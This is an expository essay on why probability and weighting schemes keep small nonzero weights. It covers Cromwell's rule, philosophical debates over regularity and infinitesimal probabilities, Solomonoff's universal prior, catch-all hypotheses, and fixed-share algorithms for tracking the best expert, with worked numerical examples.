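# Keeping a small nonzero weight on neglected considerations in AI objectives and priors

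## Why a weight of zero differs from a very small one

An agent (such as a person, a committee or an AI system) acting under uncertainty has to decide how likely each explanation of the facts is, how often to try each course of action, and how much each person's interests matter. The number it assigns in each case is a weight. Statistics, machine learning and ethics all contain rules against letting a weight fall to exactly zero, because a very small weight can grow when the agent learns that it was too small, while a weight of zero often cannot. These rules also have drawbacks, since most neglected possibilities deserve to be neglected. The main question is when a small guaranteed weight keeps the agent from overlooking something important and when it causes harm of its own.

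### How evidence moves a belief

The weight on a belief is a probability. In *The Philosophy of Statistics*, the statistician Dennis Lindley (2000) used an urn to explain what that number means. If rain tomorrow seems to someone exactly as uncertain as drawing a red ball at random from an urn of 100 balls, 30 of them red, then that person's probability of rain is 0.3.

Bayes' rule states how a probability should change when evidence comes in. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare two hypotheses by ratio:

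posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Multiplying the odds before the evidence (the prior odds) by the likelihood ratio gives the odds after it (the posterior odds). The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. In *Introduction to Bayes' rule*, Yudkowsky (2016) gives the example of a patient from a population with one sick person for every four healthy ones, so the prior odds of sickness are 1:4. A test comes back positive for 90% of sick people and 30% of healthy people, a likelihood ratio of 3:1. A positive result changes the odds to 3:4 and raises the probability of sickness from 20% to 3/7, or about 43%.

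Taking logarithms turns the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition. Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, a page on an explanatory mathematics website, counts each factor of two as one bit of evidence. An observation that is twice as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false adds one bit, whatever the starting odds.

A hypothesis with a prior of one in a million has odds of 1:999,999. Twenty independent observations, each giving one bit of evidence for the hypothesis, multiply those odds by 2^20, or 1,048,576. The posterior odds are 1,048,576:999,999, so the hypothesis is now slightly more likely to be true than false.

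| Evidence in favour | Prior of one in a million | Prior of one in a billion | Prior of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0001% | 0.0000001% | 0 |
| 10 bits | 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0 |
| 20 bits | 51% | 0.1% | 0 |
| 30 bits | 99.9% | 52% | 0 |
| 40 bits | 99.9999% | 99.9% | 0 |

It takes only about ten more bits of evidence to make up for a prior that is a thousand times too small. This is why people who recommend small priors seldom worry much about the exact figure. The essay site Read the Sequences gives the example of a lottery in which any given ticket has odds of 1:131,115,984 of winning. With 28 bits of evidence about the winning combination, the odds rise to roughly 2:1 in favour, and with 34 bits the chance of error falls below 1%.

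A hypothesis with a small prior still stays improbable when the evidence for it is weak. In Arbital's medical screening example, one blood donor in 100,000 has HIV and a positive result carries a likelihood ratio of about 500:1, so the posterior odds of infection are only 1:200. A second positive result, if its errors were independent of the first, would raise the odds to 2.5:1. It seems about right that infection becomes probable only after the second result.

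The last column of the table never changes. As Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* points out, prior odds of 0:1 multiplied by any finite likelihood ratio are still 0:1. On the logarithmic scale a probability of zero lies infinitely far below even odds, and no finite number of bits covers the distance. The full form of Bayes' rule shows the same thing for any number of hypotheses. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

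P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E)

If the prior P(H) is zero, the numerator in Bayes' rule is zero, and so is the posterior. The support of a probability distribution is the set of possibilities it gives a probability above zero. Updating by Bayes' rule can therefore never add a possibility to the support.

Updating can remove hypotheses from the support, though. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance to a coin having heads on both sides, then sees it land tails. A two-headed coin cannot land tails, so the likelihood is zero, and the hypothesis's posterior probability is zero too. If the observer misread the coin, no later run of heads will restore the hypothesis, unless the calculation allowed for misreadings from the start. A worse problem arises when the evidence has probability zero under every hypothesis in the support. P(E) is then zero, so the formula divides zero by zero and the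 agent has no posterior at all.

### Cromwell's rule

In his best-known illustration, Lindley advises readers to "leave a little probability for the moon being made of green cheese", which can be as small as one in a million. A reader who assigned it zero probability would remain unmoved even if an army of astronauts returned with samples of the cheese. Statistics How To's *Cromwell's Rule* reproduces the passage from Lindley's book *Making Decisions*.

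The rule's name comes from Lindley (1980), *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics*. Lindley observed that the usual axioms of probability allow a prior of zero on something that might be true, called such a prior "unreasonably rigid", and proposed an extra requirement that if a quantity can take only finitely many values, none of them should have probability zero. Lindley suggested naming the requirement after Oliver Cromwell, who wrote to the Church of Scotland on 3 August 1650, during the English invasion of Scotland. According to Understanding Uncertainty's *Cromwell's Law*, a page from a Cambridge statistics project, Cromwell wanted the church to stop supporting the return of Charles II. In the letter, which the historian Thomas Carlyle printed in *Oliver Cromwell's Letters and Speeches*, Cromwell beseeches the church's assembly, "in the bowels of Christ, think it possible you may be mistaken".

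Cromwell's rule is the advice to give probability 0 or 1 only to what is logically false or logically true. Lindley exempted logic because a long enough calculation can settle a question such as what the millionth digit of pi is. According to Arbital, some people would extend the rule to logic too. The rule needs a different formulation for quantities that vary continuously, since a dart thrown at a board has probability zero of hitting any exact point. Lindley asked only that no open region of possible values have probability zero in these cases. Philosophers call a stronger requirement regularity, and they dispute whether rationality demands it.

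Lindley showed that choosing a model can implicitly set a probability to zero, which is harder to spot than a zero someone writes down. Suppose a scientist models a long sequence of ones and zeros as tosses of a fair coin. After 100 zeros in a row, the scientist still gives probability 1/2 to a one in the next place. The calculation is correct, but the model gave probability zero to every bias except 1/2, so no amount of data could change the prediction.

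Lindley's remedy was to treat the bias as unknown and spread a prior density over all its possible values. With an even spread, the probability of a one after 100 zeros falls to 1/102. But if the 100 entries alternate, 0101 and so on, half of them are ones and the model again gives 1/2 for the next entry, even though the pattern is obvious. A model in which each entry may depend on the one before it can predict the alternation but fails on a repeating 011. A model that looks two places back can predict that sequence too, but fails on some longer pattern. At every stage, the hypothesis that would have explained the data had zero weight because the scientist had not thought of it.

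Nobody can list every pattern in advance. Lindley's practical advice was to work with a simple model, give it a probability near one, and be ready to abandon it when surprising data arrive. This is difficult because a 1% reserve for "something else" yields no definite predictions, and without them an agent can't compute a likelihood ratio. Cromwell's rule keeps an agent from assigning zero probability to hypotheses it can state, and is a reminder to keep looking for others.

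Two people with different priors will eventually agree, given suitable data, if each gives the other's view a nonzero probability. If one of them gives zero probability to a view the other takes seriously, then, as Lindley wrote, no experiment can decide between them.

### From beliefs to choices

A belief matters in practice through the choices it leads to, and the standard account of choice is expected utility. For each action, the agent assigns every possible result a utility, which is a number for how good that result is. It multiplies each utility by the result's probability, adds up the products, and picks the action with the highest total. Lindley credits Frank Ramsey, in 1926, with being the first to ask how we should decide under uncertainty and to derive the rules of probability from the answer. Leonard Savage reached the same conclusion in 1954 from related assumptions.

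Suppose a householder can insure against flood for £200 a year. A flood would cost £300,000, and for simplicity money stands in for utility. If the householder thinks the yearly chance of a flood is one in a million, the expected loss is 30 pence a year, so the policy isn't worth buying. It isn't worth buying if the householder thinks the chance is zero either, so the two weights lead to the same choice today.

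A very small weight and a weight of zero can lead to different decisions when new evidence arrives or the stakes grow. Suppose the householder learns something about the river that is a thousand times likelier if a flood is coming than if it is not. The probability of a flood rises from one in a million to roughly one in a thousand, the expected loss rises to about £300, and the insurance becomes worth its price. The neighbour who started from zero still declines. The case for keeping small weights is that they let evidence change the decision in this way. The main case against them is that large enough stakes can also change it, without any new evidence. At a probability of one in a million, any loss above £200 million justifies the £200 premium.

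Weights can also be zero in two places besides beliefs. The first is the agent's policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The agent never takes an action with probability zero. It may get evidence about floods without looking for it, but much of the evidence about an action comes only from trying it. A diner who always goes to the same restaurant may never discover that the one next door is better, while one who tries the other place on 1% of evenings will first go there after about 100 evenings on average.

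The other place is the objective, the quantity the agent is trying to increase. Many objectives are weighted sums:

total value = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

Each u measures how well the agent serves one value, such as safety or beauty, or how well one person fares, and each w is the weight on it. If a weight is zero, the agent will sacrifice any amount of that value, or of that person's welfare, for the slightest gain elsewhere. The arithmetic does not restore the missing term. Bayes' rule revises beliefs about facts, and it can revise an objective only if the agent is also uncertain about what matters and spreads probability over the possible answers.

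A positive weight in the sum also doesn't guarantee that a consideration will affect the decision. Suppose a town council divides £100,000 between two districts, weighting their benefits at 0.99 and 0.01. If each district's benefit is proportional to the money it receives, the council gets the largest weighted total by giving everything to the favoured district. If benefits grow with the logarithm of the money, so that each extra pound helps less than the last, the best split is £99,000 and £1,000.

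### Priors, floors and thresholds

"Keep a little weight on it" can therefore mean several different things, and much confusion comes from running them together.

A positive prior is a starting probability above zero, with no limit on how far later evidence may lower it. For example, someone looking for lost keys may start by thinking there is a small chance they are in the car, search it thoroughly, and then consider it very unlikely that the keys are there. Cromwell's rule requires only that the prior be positive.

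A standing floor is a minimum weight that the agent restores at every step, whatever the evidence. For example, if an airport randomly searches at least one passenger in a hundred, a traveller with 500 clean trips still has at least a 1% chance of being searched on the next. With n options and a minimum of ε for each, a simple way to build a floor is to replace every weight w with (1 − nε)w + ε. A floor and a positive prior give different results when circumstances change. Suppose evidence has pushed a hypothesis 40 bits below even odds, to about one in a trillion, and then the hypothesis becomes true. Without a floor, it needs 40 bits of new evidence to return to even odds. With a floor of one in a thousand, it needs about ten.

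An outcome floor is a minimum on what a value or person actually receives, such as a parent's promise that every child will get at least one slice of cake. A weight doesn't guarantee a minimum. If the parent only counts each child's enjoyment when deciding how to cut the cake, a child with a low weight may get none.

A threshold does the opposite of a floor, because the agent treats any probability below it as zero. For example, a commuter might drive over a bridge without considering the one-in-a-billion chance that it collapses today. If the commuter ignores that probability when choosing a route but still keeps track of it, a report of cracks in the bridge can raise it above the threshold. But if the commuter sets the probability itself to zero, it becomes a prior of zero, which the report can't raise.

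Each way of protecting small weights risks noise or exploitation. A permanent minimum of 0.1% on each of 500 options takes up half of the total weight, even if nearly all of them are worthless. An agent that never lets a probability reach zero may be exploited by anyone who can describe a large enough prize or disaster, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging.

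## Does rationality forbid assigning probability zero?

Lindley offered Cromwell's rule as practical advice. Some philosophers go further and hold that anyone who gives probability zero to something possible is irrational. Their thesis, regularity, adds one condition to the usual axioms of probability:

if X is possible, then P(X) > 0

The axioms already forbid negative probabilities, so regularity only changes "at least zero" to "more than zero". It also limits certainty, since a person who is certain of a claim gives its negation a probability of zero. In his lecture slides *Staying Regular?*, Hájek lists Rudolf Carnap, Leonard Savage and David Lewis among the supporters of regularity, and then argues that it is false.

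### What "possible" means

Regularity is only as clear as the word "possible", and Tang, in *Regularity Reformulated*, shows that its supporters have meant different things by it.

Carnap, Abner Shimony and John Kemeny meant logical possibility, in which a claim is possible if the laws of logic do not rule it out. This standard is too demanding. "Clinton is the number 17", one of Hájek's examples, breaks no law of logic, but giving it a probability of zero does not seem wrong.

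Lewis meant metaphysical possibility, or truth in at least one way the world could have been. The world could have contained no thinking beings, so this version requires everyone to give nonzero probability to there being none, even though anyone who assigns a probability is a thinking being. The metaphysical version is also too lax in some cases. Many philosophers hold that water could not have been anything other than H2O. If they are right, this version lets a person be certain of water's chemical formula before doing any chemistry.

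Hájek thinks the most promising version of the rule uses doxastic possibility, which covers whatever the agent can't rule out. But if believing a claim is enough to rule out its negation, the rule lets someone who believes that no asteroid hit the Earth in 400 BCE be certain of it, which isn't open-minded. And if giving a claim probability zero is enough to rule it out, nobody can break the rule.

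Tang proposes a repaired rule, under which a person should be certain of a claim only if one can know, without looking at the world, that nobody in that person's position could be certain of it and wrong. This rule allows me to be certain that I exist, because I can't be certain of that and mistaken, but it forbids certainty about the asteroid.

### The argument from learning

Lewis's main argument, from 1980, is that a person who starts from zero will "stubbornly refuse to believe some propositions no matter what the evidence". Easwaran (2014), in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, sets out the premises:

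1. For any claim a reasonable person can't rule out, some evidence would make that person confident of it.
2. On learning B, a reasonable person replaces the probability of each claim A with the probability of A given B.
3. The probability of A given B is P(A and B) / P(B).

The second and third premises together amount to updating by Bayes' rule, which never raises a probability of zero. Starting from zero would therefore contradict the first premise, so a reasonable person never starts there.

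Easwaran and Hájek both reject the third premise. Suppose a dart lands at random on a line running from 0 to 1. The probability that it landed on 1/2, given that it landed on 1/2, is obviously 1. The formula gives zero divided by zero. Karl Popper and Alfréd Rényi developed theories that avoid this by treating conditional probability as basic. They keep the product rule,

P(A given B) × P(B) = P(A and B)

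but when P(B) is zero the rule holds whatever value P(A given B) takes. Someone who learns that the dart landed on either 1/4 or 1/2 can therefore move from a probability of zero for 1/2 to a probability of one half.

Perhaps nobody could ever learn an exact position, because no instrument measures one exactly. Easwaran replies that assigning zero is then not stubborn, since nobody will ever get the evidence that ought to overturn it. Pruss (2021), in *On two arguments for Bayesian regularity*, similarly argues that problems with conditioning on events of probability zero are no reason to forbid assigning zero to events on which nobody would ever condition.

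These replies work for points on a line, but they don't help the householder who assigns probability zero to a flood. A high reading on a river gauge has a positive probability, so by the product rule the probability of a flood given that reading must also be zero, on Popper's theory as well as the standard one. Lewis's argument is sound for everyday zeros like this one.

Lewis applied regularity only to a person's starting probabilities, because conditioning on evidence makes the person certain of it. Greco (2025), in *Humility and Complexity*, finds this restriction hard to justify. A person can foresee becoming certain of something false, for example by misreading a coin, and the argument about learning applies just as well to that mistake. One remedy is Richard Jeffrey's updating rule, which lets an observation shift probabilities without raising any of them to 1.

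### The argument from betting

A Dutch book is a set of bets that a person's own probabilities make acceptable but that together guarantee a loss. Philosophers use Dutch books to argue that degrees of belief should obey the axioms of probability. Assigning probability zero leads to a milder problem, in which a person finds a bet acceptable despite a possible loss and no possible gain. Suppose a bet pays £1 if A is true. Someone who gives A a probability of zero regards £0 as a fair price at which to sell the bet. The seller loses £1 if A is true and gains nothing if it is false. Carnap called immunity to such bets strict coherence.

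The blog post *The Dutch Book Argument for Regularity* extends the argument to zeros that are only implied by a person's other probabilities. Suppose someone assigns probability 1/2 to rain tomorrow and also 1/2 to tomorrow being both rainy and hot. They haven't stated a probability for a cool, rainy day, but the other two imply that it is zero. At those probabilities, the person will sell, for £5, a bet that pays £10 if it rains, and buy, for £5, a bet that pays £10 if it is rainy and hot. The bets cancel out on a hot, rainy day and neither pays on a dry day, but on a cool, rainy day the person loses £10.

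Easwaran answers that probabilities commit a person to selling a bet for more than its expected value and to buying it for less, but not to doing either at exactly that value. The person can then break the tie by refusing a sale that might lose money and can't make any. This change blocks the argument for regularity, which depends entirely on the tie, but not the ordinary Dutch book argument. If a set of bets is sure to lose £1, it is still sure to lose after each price moves by a fraction of a penny in the bettor's favour.

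Hájek draws a more radical conclusion from a similar case, that expected utility theory needs revising. One option pays a million dollars if the dart lands on exactly 1/2, and the other always pays nothing. The first is plainly better, even though both have an expected value of zero.

Tang finds a gap in Shimony's version of the argument, which assumes that if a claim could be false, someone certain of it could lose a bet on it. Nobody can lose a bet that they exist, even though they might not have existed. With the gap closed, the argument supports Tang's repaired rule, not the logical version of the rule that Shimony wanted.

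Raising the stakes makes the argument more vivid but no stronger. Timothy Williamson pointed out that someone who assigns probability 1 to a claim should accept a penny in return for being tortured if the claim is false. Easwaran notes that the same is true of someone whose probability is close enough to 1. Similarly, a person who gives A one chance in a million will sell a bet that pays £1 if A is true for anything above a ten-thousandth of a penny, which is hardly more prudent than giving it away.

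Regularity has its own difficulty with stakes, according to a 2012 argument by Hájek that Greco reports. We can coherently suppose that any given action leads to a gamble of infinite expected utility. Regularity requires a positive probability for that supposition, and any positive fraction of infinity is infinite. Every action is therefore infinitely good or has no defined value.

### The argument from strength of evidence

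Another argument for regularity is that confidence should match evidence. Certainty is appropriate only when the evidence is beyond dispute, and the evidence for a claim that might be false is always open to dispute. In Easwaran's sharper version of this argument, a claim that might be true is more likely than a contradiction. Since a contradiction has probability zero, the claim must have a probability above zero.

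Easwaran denies the last step's assumption that whenever one claim is more likely than another, its probability is a larger number. A model of someone's beliefs contains a set of possibilities as well as the numbers attached to them. "The dart lands on 1/2" is true in one of those possibilities and "the dart lands nowhere and somewhere" is true in none, so the model can rank the first above the second even though both have probability zero. Conditional probabilities can also give this ranking, because the first claim is certain given that one of the two is true.

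*Primitive Conditional Probabilities, Subset Relations and Comparative Regularity* (Thong, 2023) gives a case that these devices get wrong. Someone draws a number at random between 0 and 1. Event A is that it falls between 0.1 and 0.2, including 0.1 but not 0.2. Event B is that it falls between 0.8 and 0.9, including both ends. If A also included 0.2, the two events would be equally likely. So if every possible outcome makes an event more likely, A must be slightly less likely than B. But nothing in the model ranks B higher, because both events have probability 0.1, neither contains the other, and each has probability 1/2 given that one of them happened.

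Thong allows that some other way of ranking might succeed. DiBella (2022) constructed an ordering with the right properties in *Fair Infinite Lotteries, Qualitative Probability, and Regularity*. The difficulty is recovering that ordering from ordinary numbers.

Thong (2025), in *Not staying regular?*, proves that four claims cannot all be true:

- Rational degrees of belief are real numbers.
- Comparisons between those numbers, together with relations between sets, settle which events a rational agent is more confident in.
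- A higher conditional probability brings greater confidence.
- Two particular ways of ordering the events in a lottery over the whole numbers are each the ordering of some rational agent.

The proof doesn't refute regularity, because regularity isn't one of the four. It most threatens the view of those who, like Easwaran, want to rank the possible above the impossible while keeping ordinary numbers.

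### Endless heads and a dartboard

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin once a second forever. The probability that the first n tosses all land heads is 1/2^n. An endless run of heads must be less likely than this for every n, and no positive real number is that small. Yet endless heads is just as possible as any other endless sequence. The exact value of a physical constant raises the same problem, because measurements leave open a continuous range of values and no single value in it can have much probability.

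Lewis and Brian Skyrms replied that probabilities need not be real numbers. They could also be infinitesimals, which are greater than zero but smaller than 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and every other positive real number. In the 1960s Abraham Robinson constructed the hyperreal numbers, which include infinitesimals and obey the usual laws of arithmetic. An endless run of heads could then have an infinitesimal probability.

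Williamson argued in 2007 that even this fails. Let coin 1 start at the first second and coin 2 at the second, and let p be the probability that coin 1 lands heads forever. Coin 2 faces the same endless series a second later, so its probability of endless heads is also p. From the second toss on, coin 1 keeps pace with coin 2, so the probability that all of coin 1's later tosses land heads is p too. But coin 1 lands heads forever only if its first toss lands heads and all the later ones do:

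p = 1/2 × p

The only solution is p = 0, even with infinitesimals, because they obey the same arithmetic. Howson (2017), in *Regularity and infinitely tossed coins*, rejects the argument. In Howson's corrected version, regularity survives, but a principle about shifting a sequence of tosses by one place fails.

Parker's *More Trouble for Regular Probabilities* gives an example that does not require infinite time. Suppose a dartboard has infinitely many spokes running from its centre to its edge, each one radian (about 57 degrees) further round than the last. A full turn is 2π radians and π is irrational, so no two spokes coincide. Rotating the whole pattern by one radian moves each spoke to the next one's position and leaves the first position empty, so the rotated pattern is the original with the first spoke missing.

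If every possible landing point adds some probability, the dart is more likely to hit the original pattern than the rotated one, although they have the same shape. A regular probability therefore can't stay the same under every rotation of the board. The usual uniform distribution avoids this by giving both patterns probability zero. A defender of regularity may say that the original pattern has more points. Parker replies that this gives up a symmetry we expect from the laws of physics, and describes further cases in which the two sets don't overlap.

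### What infinitesimals cannot do

One of Easwaran's two objections to infinitesimal degrees of belief is that no calculation produces them for ordinary events. The hyperreals include infinite whole numbers, so suppose a fair coin is tossed N times, where N is one of them. The probability of N heads in a row is 1/2^N, which is infinitesimal. A run of N heads includes the ordinary endless run of heads, so the endless run must be at least as likely. But for any infinitesimal, some infinite N makes 1/2^N larger. The probability of endless heads would therefore have to be above every infinitesimal and below every positive real number, and no hyperreal lies between them.

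Easwaran's other objection addresses a reply that a supporter could make, that a person can have an infinitesimal degree of belief without calculating it. If beliefs depend on physical facts, and real numbers describe all physical quantities, then some function must lead from real numbers to infinitesimal beliefs. Proving that such a function exists requires adding the axiom of choice to the basic axioms of set theory. This is the axiom that infinitely many arbitrary selections are possible, even without a rule for making them. Easwaran thinks it implausible that the link between brains and beliefs is so complicated. The objection depends on assumptions about physics and the mind, and Easwaran does not present it as a final refutation.

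A richer number system might avoid both objections, but it would not work for every set of possibilities. *Cardinality and Bayesian regularity* (Pruss, 2012) uses a theorem about the sizes of infinite sets to show that, for any fixed range of probability values, some set of possibilities is too large for every member to have a positive probability. Hájek compares the dispute to an arms race that regularity's opponents can always win.

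Infinitesimals have a more serious defect for an agent that wants to be able to correct its mistakes. Easwaran shows that if a hypothesis starts with an infinitesimal probability, its probability stays infinitesimal whatever the agent learns, unless the evidence itself had an infinitesimal probability. Such a prior is technically regular, but it is as hard to unlearn as a prior of zero.

Pruss (2021), in *A Classical Way Forward for the Regularity and Normalization Problems*, suggests giving up the demand for complete regularity. Some zero-probability cases, such as endless coin tosses, don't come up in scientific practice. Pruss argues that scientists can handle those that do with ordinary real numbers, by choosing a distribution that preserves "enough" regularity. Statisticians already do something similar when one exact value matters. A physicist who wants to know whether the exponent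 in a force law is exactly 2 can put half of the probability on 2 and spread the other half over the neighbouring values. The value under test then has a positive probability, even though the other single values still have probability zero.

### Many hypotheses without a common minimum

Every hypothesis that can be written as a finite text can be placed on a single infinite list, with shorter texts first and texts of equal length in alphabetical order, so the set of these hypotheses is countable. Ordinary real numbers are enough to give every member of a countable set a positive probability. The first can have 1/2, the next 1/4, the next 1/8 and so on, for a total of 1.

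Infinitely many mutually exclusive hypotheses can't all share a positive minimum probability, however. If n of them each have a probability of at least f, their total is at least n × f, which can't exceed 1, so n can't exceed 1/f. For example, at most 100 hypotheses can have 1% each. The same limit explains why the points on a line can't all have positive probability. At most two points can have a probability of 1/2 or more, at most three can have 1/3 or more, and so on. Every point with a positive probability belongs to at least one of these finite groups, so such points are countable, but a line has uncountably many points.

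The weights on an endless list must therefore shrink towards zero, but they can shrink at very different speeds. For example, the weights also add up to 1 if the kth hypothesis gets a weight of 1/(k(k+1)).

| Place in the list | Halving weights | Evidence needed to reach even odds | Weights of 1/(k(k+1)) | Evidence needed to reach even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1/1,024 | 10 bits | 1/110 | 7 bits |
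| 100 | 1/2^100 | 100 bits | 1/10,100 | 13 bits |
| 1,000 | 1/2^1,000 | 1,000 bits | 1/1,001,000 | 20 bits |

With halving weights, the thousandth hypothesis has a weight that is positive but practically zero. An agent using the slower weights could come to believe that hypothesis after a modest experiment, although only the first 31 hypotheses have weights above 0.1%. For an endless list of hypotheses, the order of the list and how fast the weights decline matter far more than whether the weights are positive.

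The standard way to choose the weights is the universal prior, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in the early 1960s. It treats each hypothesis as a computer program that predicts the data. If the shortest program for a hypothesis is L bits long, the hypothesis gets a weight of about 2^(−L), so a 30-bit hypothesis starts with about a thousandth of the weight of a 20-bit one.

If you write a program by tossing a fair coin for each bit, a particular program of L bits comes up with probability 2^(−L), which is its weight. The programming language allows no program to be the beginning of another, so each series of tosses produces at most one program, and the weights can't add up to more than 1.

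The universal prior can handle the repeating sequences that Lindley's simple models could not. A short program prints 0101 forever, another prints 011 forever, and both have positive weight from the start. The agent also loses only a limited amount by not knowing the right program in advance. Its prediction is a weighted average over all programs, so if the right program is L bits long, the probability the agent gives to any data is at least 2^(−L) times the probability that program gives. Measured in log probability, the agent's total shortfall is therefore at most L bits. If the right program is 50 bits long, the agent falls behind by at most 50 bits, even over a billion observations.

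No computer can calculate the universal prior exactly, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for a given output. The weights also depend on the programming language. Changing the language alters every program's length by at most a fixed number of bits, but that number may be large.

Giving the truth positive weight is valuable even without Solomonoff's particular weights. As *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* explains, if an agent's hypotheses are countable and one of them is true, the agent's beliefs converge on it with probability 1. However, an agent that chooses its own observations may never make the ones it needs. If none of the hypotheses is true, the agent's beliefs may stay wrong forever.

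### Hypotheses nobody has formulated

No actual agent considers every hypothesis it could write down. Greco thinks this is a better objection to regularity than any puzzle about infinity. The hypothesis that I am a brain in a vat is coherent, as are countless others, so someone who gave every coherent possibility a nonzero probability would have to keep track of a vast number of them. In 1990 the computer scientist Gregory Cooper proved that exact Bayesian updating is NP-hard, so every known method can become impractically slow as the number of variables grows. Approximate methods are much faster, but they also need a manageable list of hypotheses.

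Leaving a possibility off the list amounts to giving it probability zero. A poker player who considers only the 52 standard cards has assigned them a total probability of 1, which leaves none for the possibility that a practical joker is holding what Greco calls an "earl of quills".

Shimony's remedy was to assign a positive probability to a catch-all hypothesis that none of the listed hypotheses is true. This solves the arithmetical problem of where a new theory's probability should come from. An agent that reserves 1% for the catch-all can move a tenth of it to a newly proposed theory, which then starts at 0.1% and needs about ten bits of evidence to reach even odds.

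Lindley found that the catch-all makes no definite predictions. An agent can partly solve this by giving it crude ones. Suppose the agent's only listed hypothesis is that each entry in a sequence of ones and zeros has a 90% chance of being a one, while the catch-all, which starts with a probability of 1%, treats both digits as equally likely. After 100 entries, half of them ones, the data are about 10^22 times more likely under the catch-all, which now holds almost all the probability. The agent has learned that its hypothesis is wrong, but not what should replace it. Choosing an action is harder still, because the agent also needs to know how well each action would turn out if something nobody has thought of were true.

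Greco adds that a catch-all leaves other zeros in place. A player may use a model in which calling a bet with the better hand always wins the pot. But the loser might pull out a gun, and a reserve for strange cards doesn't cover that. Greco would rather the player be willing to throw the model away and build another. I think the two approaches complement each other, because a reserve is an easy way to notice that the model has failed, but someone still has to build the next one.

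The core requirement of regularity still holds for an agent with finitely many hypotheses. Such an agent can give, for example, 20 hypotheses and a catch-all ordinary positive priors, so the problems from the dartboard and endless-coin examples don't arise. Lewis's argument applies in full, because any evidence the agent might plausibly meet has positive probability, and updating on such evidence can't raise a hypothesis from zero. The agent should therefore give a positive prior to every hypothesis on its list that it can't rule out, large enough that evidence it can realistically collect could make the hypothesis probable. It isn't required to do the same for every coherent possibility, which would be impossible.

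## Minimum weights on hypotheses when the world can change

Sensible positive priors on a list of hypotheses work well for an agent if the same hypothesis stays true, but they may not be enough if a different one becomes true later.

Suppose a river authority has two models of water levels, one for the river with its upstream dam and one for the river without it. While the dam stands, the first model gains one bit of evidence over the second each day, so after 1,000 days the second is 1,000 bits behind. If the dam then bursts and the second model starts gaining one bit a day on the first, it needs another 1,000 days to catch up. For most of that time the authority relies almost entirely on the wrong model, even though the second model has a positive prior and Bayes' rule raises its weight every day after the burst.

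### Exponential weights and fixed share

Researchers who study this problem call each source of forecasts an expert, whether it is a person or a formula. After each round, every expert incurs a loss, a number that measures how bad its forecast was. The agent's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of some benchmark. The usual benchmark is the best single expert, which may be a poor benchmark. Mohri and Yang (2017), in *Online Learning with Automata-based Expert Sequences*, give the example of baseball, where different teams have dominated at different times and perhaps none has done well in every recent season. A more demanding benchmark is the best sequence of experts with a limited number of switches between them.

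The standard way to learn which expert to trust is the exponential-weights update:

1. Give each of the n experts a weight of 1/n.
2. In each round, forecast with the weighted average of the experts' forecasts, then observe each expert's loss.
3. Multiply each expert's weight by e^(−η × loss), where e is about 2.718 and η, the learning rate, sets how sharply the agent reacts.
4. Divide all the weights by their total, so that they add up to 1 again.

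The update reduces to Bayes' rule when η is 1 and an expert's loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, because step 3 then multiplies the expert's weight by that probability. For this reason, Bousquet and Warmuth (2002) describe the update as a generalisation of Bayes' rule in *Tracking a Small Set of Experts by Mixing Past Posteriors*.

The fixed-share algorithm, which Herbster and Warmuth (1998) introduced in *Tracking the Best Expert*, adds a fifth step. Every expert gives up a fraction α of its weight, and the agent divides the proceeds equally:

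new weight = (1 − α) × old weight + α/n

With ten experts and α = 0.01, no weight can fall below 0.001. This is a standing floor.

Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2012), in *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)*, prove a bound on what the agent can lose by using it. If every loss lies between 0 and 1, there are T rounds, and the benchmark changes expert k times, then

regret ≤ (1/η) × [ln n + k ln(n/α) + (T − 1 − k) ln(1/(1 − α))] + ηT/8

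The first term in the brackets is the shortfall from having to find the first good expert, and the second comes from having to find a new one after each change. The third comes from giving weight to other experts in rounds when nothing changes. The last term, outside the brackets, comes from reacting strongly to each loss. With the best settings of α and η, the shortfall with three changes among ten experts is at most about 133 units over 1,000 rounds and about 1,640 over 100,000. The bound on the average shortfall per round therefore drops from 0.13 to 0.016. The bound holds for any sequence of losses, even one that an opponent chose.

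### How long recovery takes

In an example with ten experts and a learning rate of 0.5, expert A loses one unit per round for 1,000 rounds while expert B loses nothing, and then they swap roles. The other eight lose one unit in every round. Without a floor, the ratio of A's weight to B's is multiplied by e^(−0.5), or about 0.61, each round before the swap, and falls to e^(−500), about 10^(−217). After the swap, the ratio grows by a factor of about 1.65 each round, so A needs another 1,000 rounds to catch up.

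Rounding on a computer can make this worse. If the program stores weights as ordinary 64-bit floating-point numbers rather than as logarithms, A's weight becomes exactly zero after about 1,490 losing rounds.

Now suppose the agent raises any weight below 0.001 back to 0.001 and scales the others down so that the total stays at 1. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues show that this method has almost the same guarantee as fixed share. When the swap comes, A has a weight of 0.001 and B has 0.991. A must gain a factor of 991 to catch up, which takes 14 rounds, since e^(0.5 × 13.8) is about 991. Fixed share with α = 0.01 is slightly faster, at about 11 rounds, because the weight it adds each round keeps A at about 0.0025.

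| Minimum weight for each expert | Loss it causes over 1,000 settled rounds | Approximate rounds to catch up after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 90 | 9 |
| 0.001 | 9 | 14 |
| 0.0001 | 0.9 | 18 |
| 0.000001 | 0.009 | 28 |

The middle column shows the loss caused by the minimum weight. While B is the only good expert, a minimum of 0.001 keeps 0.009 of the total weight on nine bad ones, which adds 9 units of loss over 1,000 rounds. Making the minimum a hundred times smaller, from 0.0001 to 0.000001, adds only about nine rounds to the recovery, because recovery time depends on the logarithm of the minimum. Each round of recovery adds about one unit of loss, so for one swap after 1,000 rounds the best minimum in the table is 0.0001.

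### Choosing the mixing rate

The regret bound gives a general rule for choosing α. Only two parts of it depend on α:

k ln(1/α) + (T − 1 − k) ln(1/(1 − α))

Raising α makes the first part smaller and the second larger. The total is lowest where the two effects balance, which calculus puts at k/α = (T − 1 − k)/(1 − α). Solving for α gives

α = k/(T − 1)

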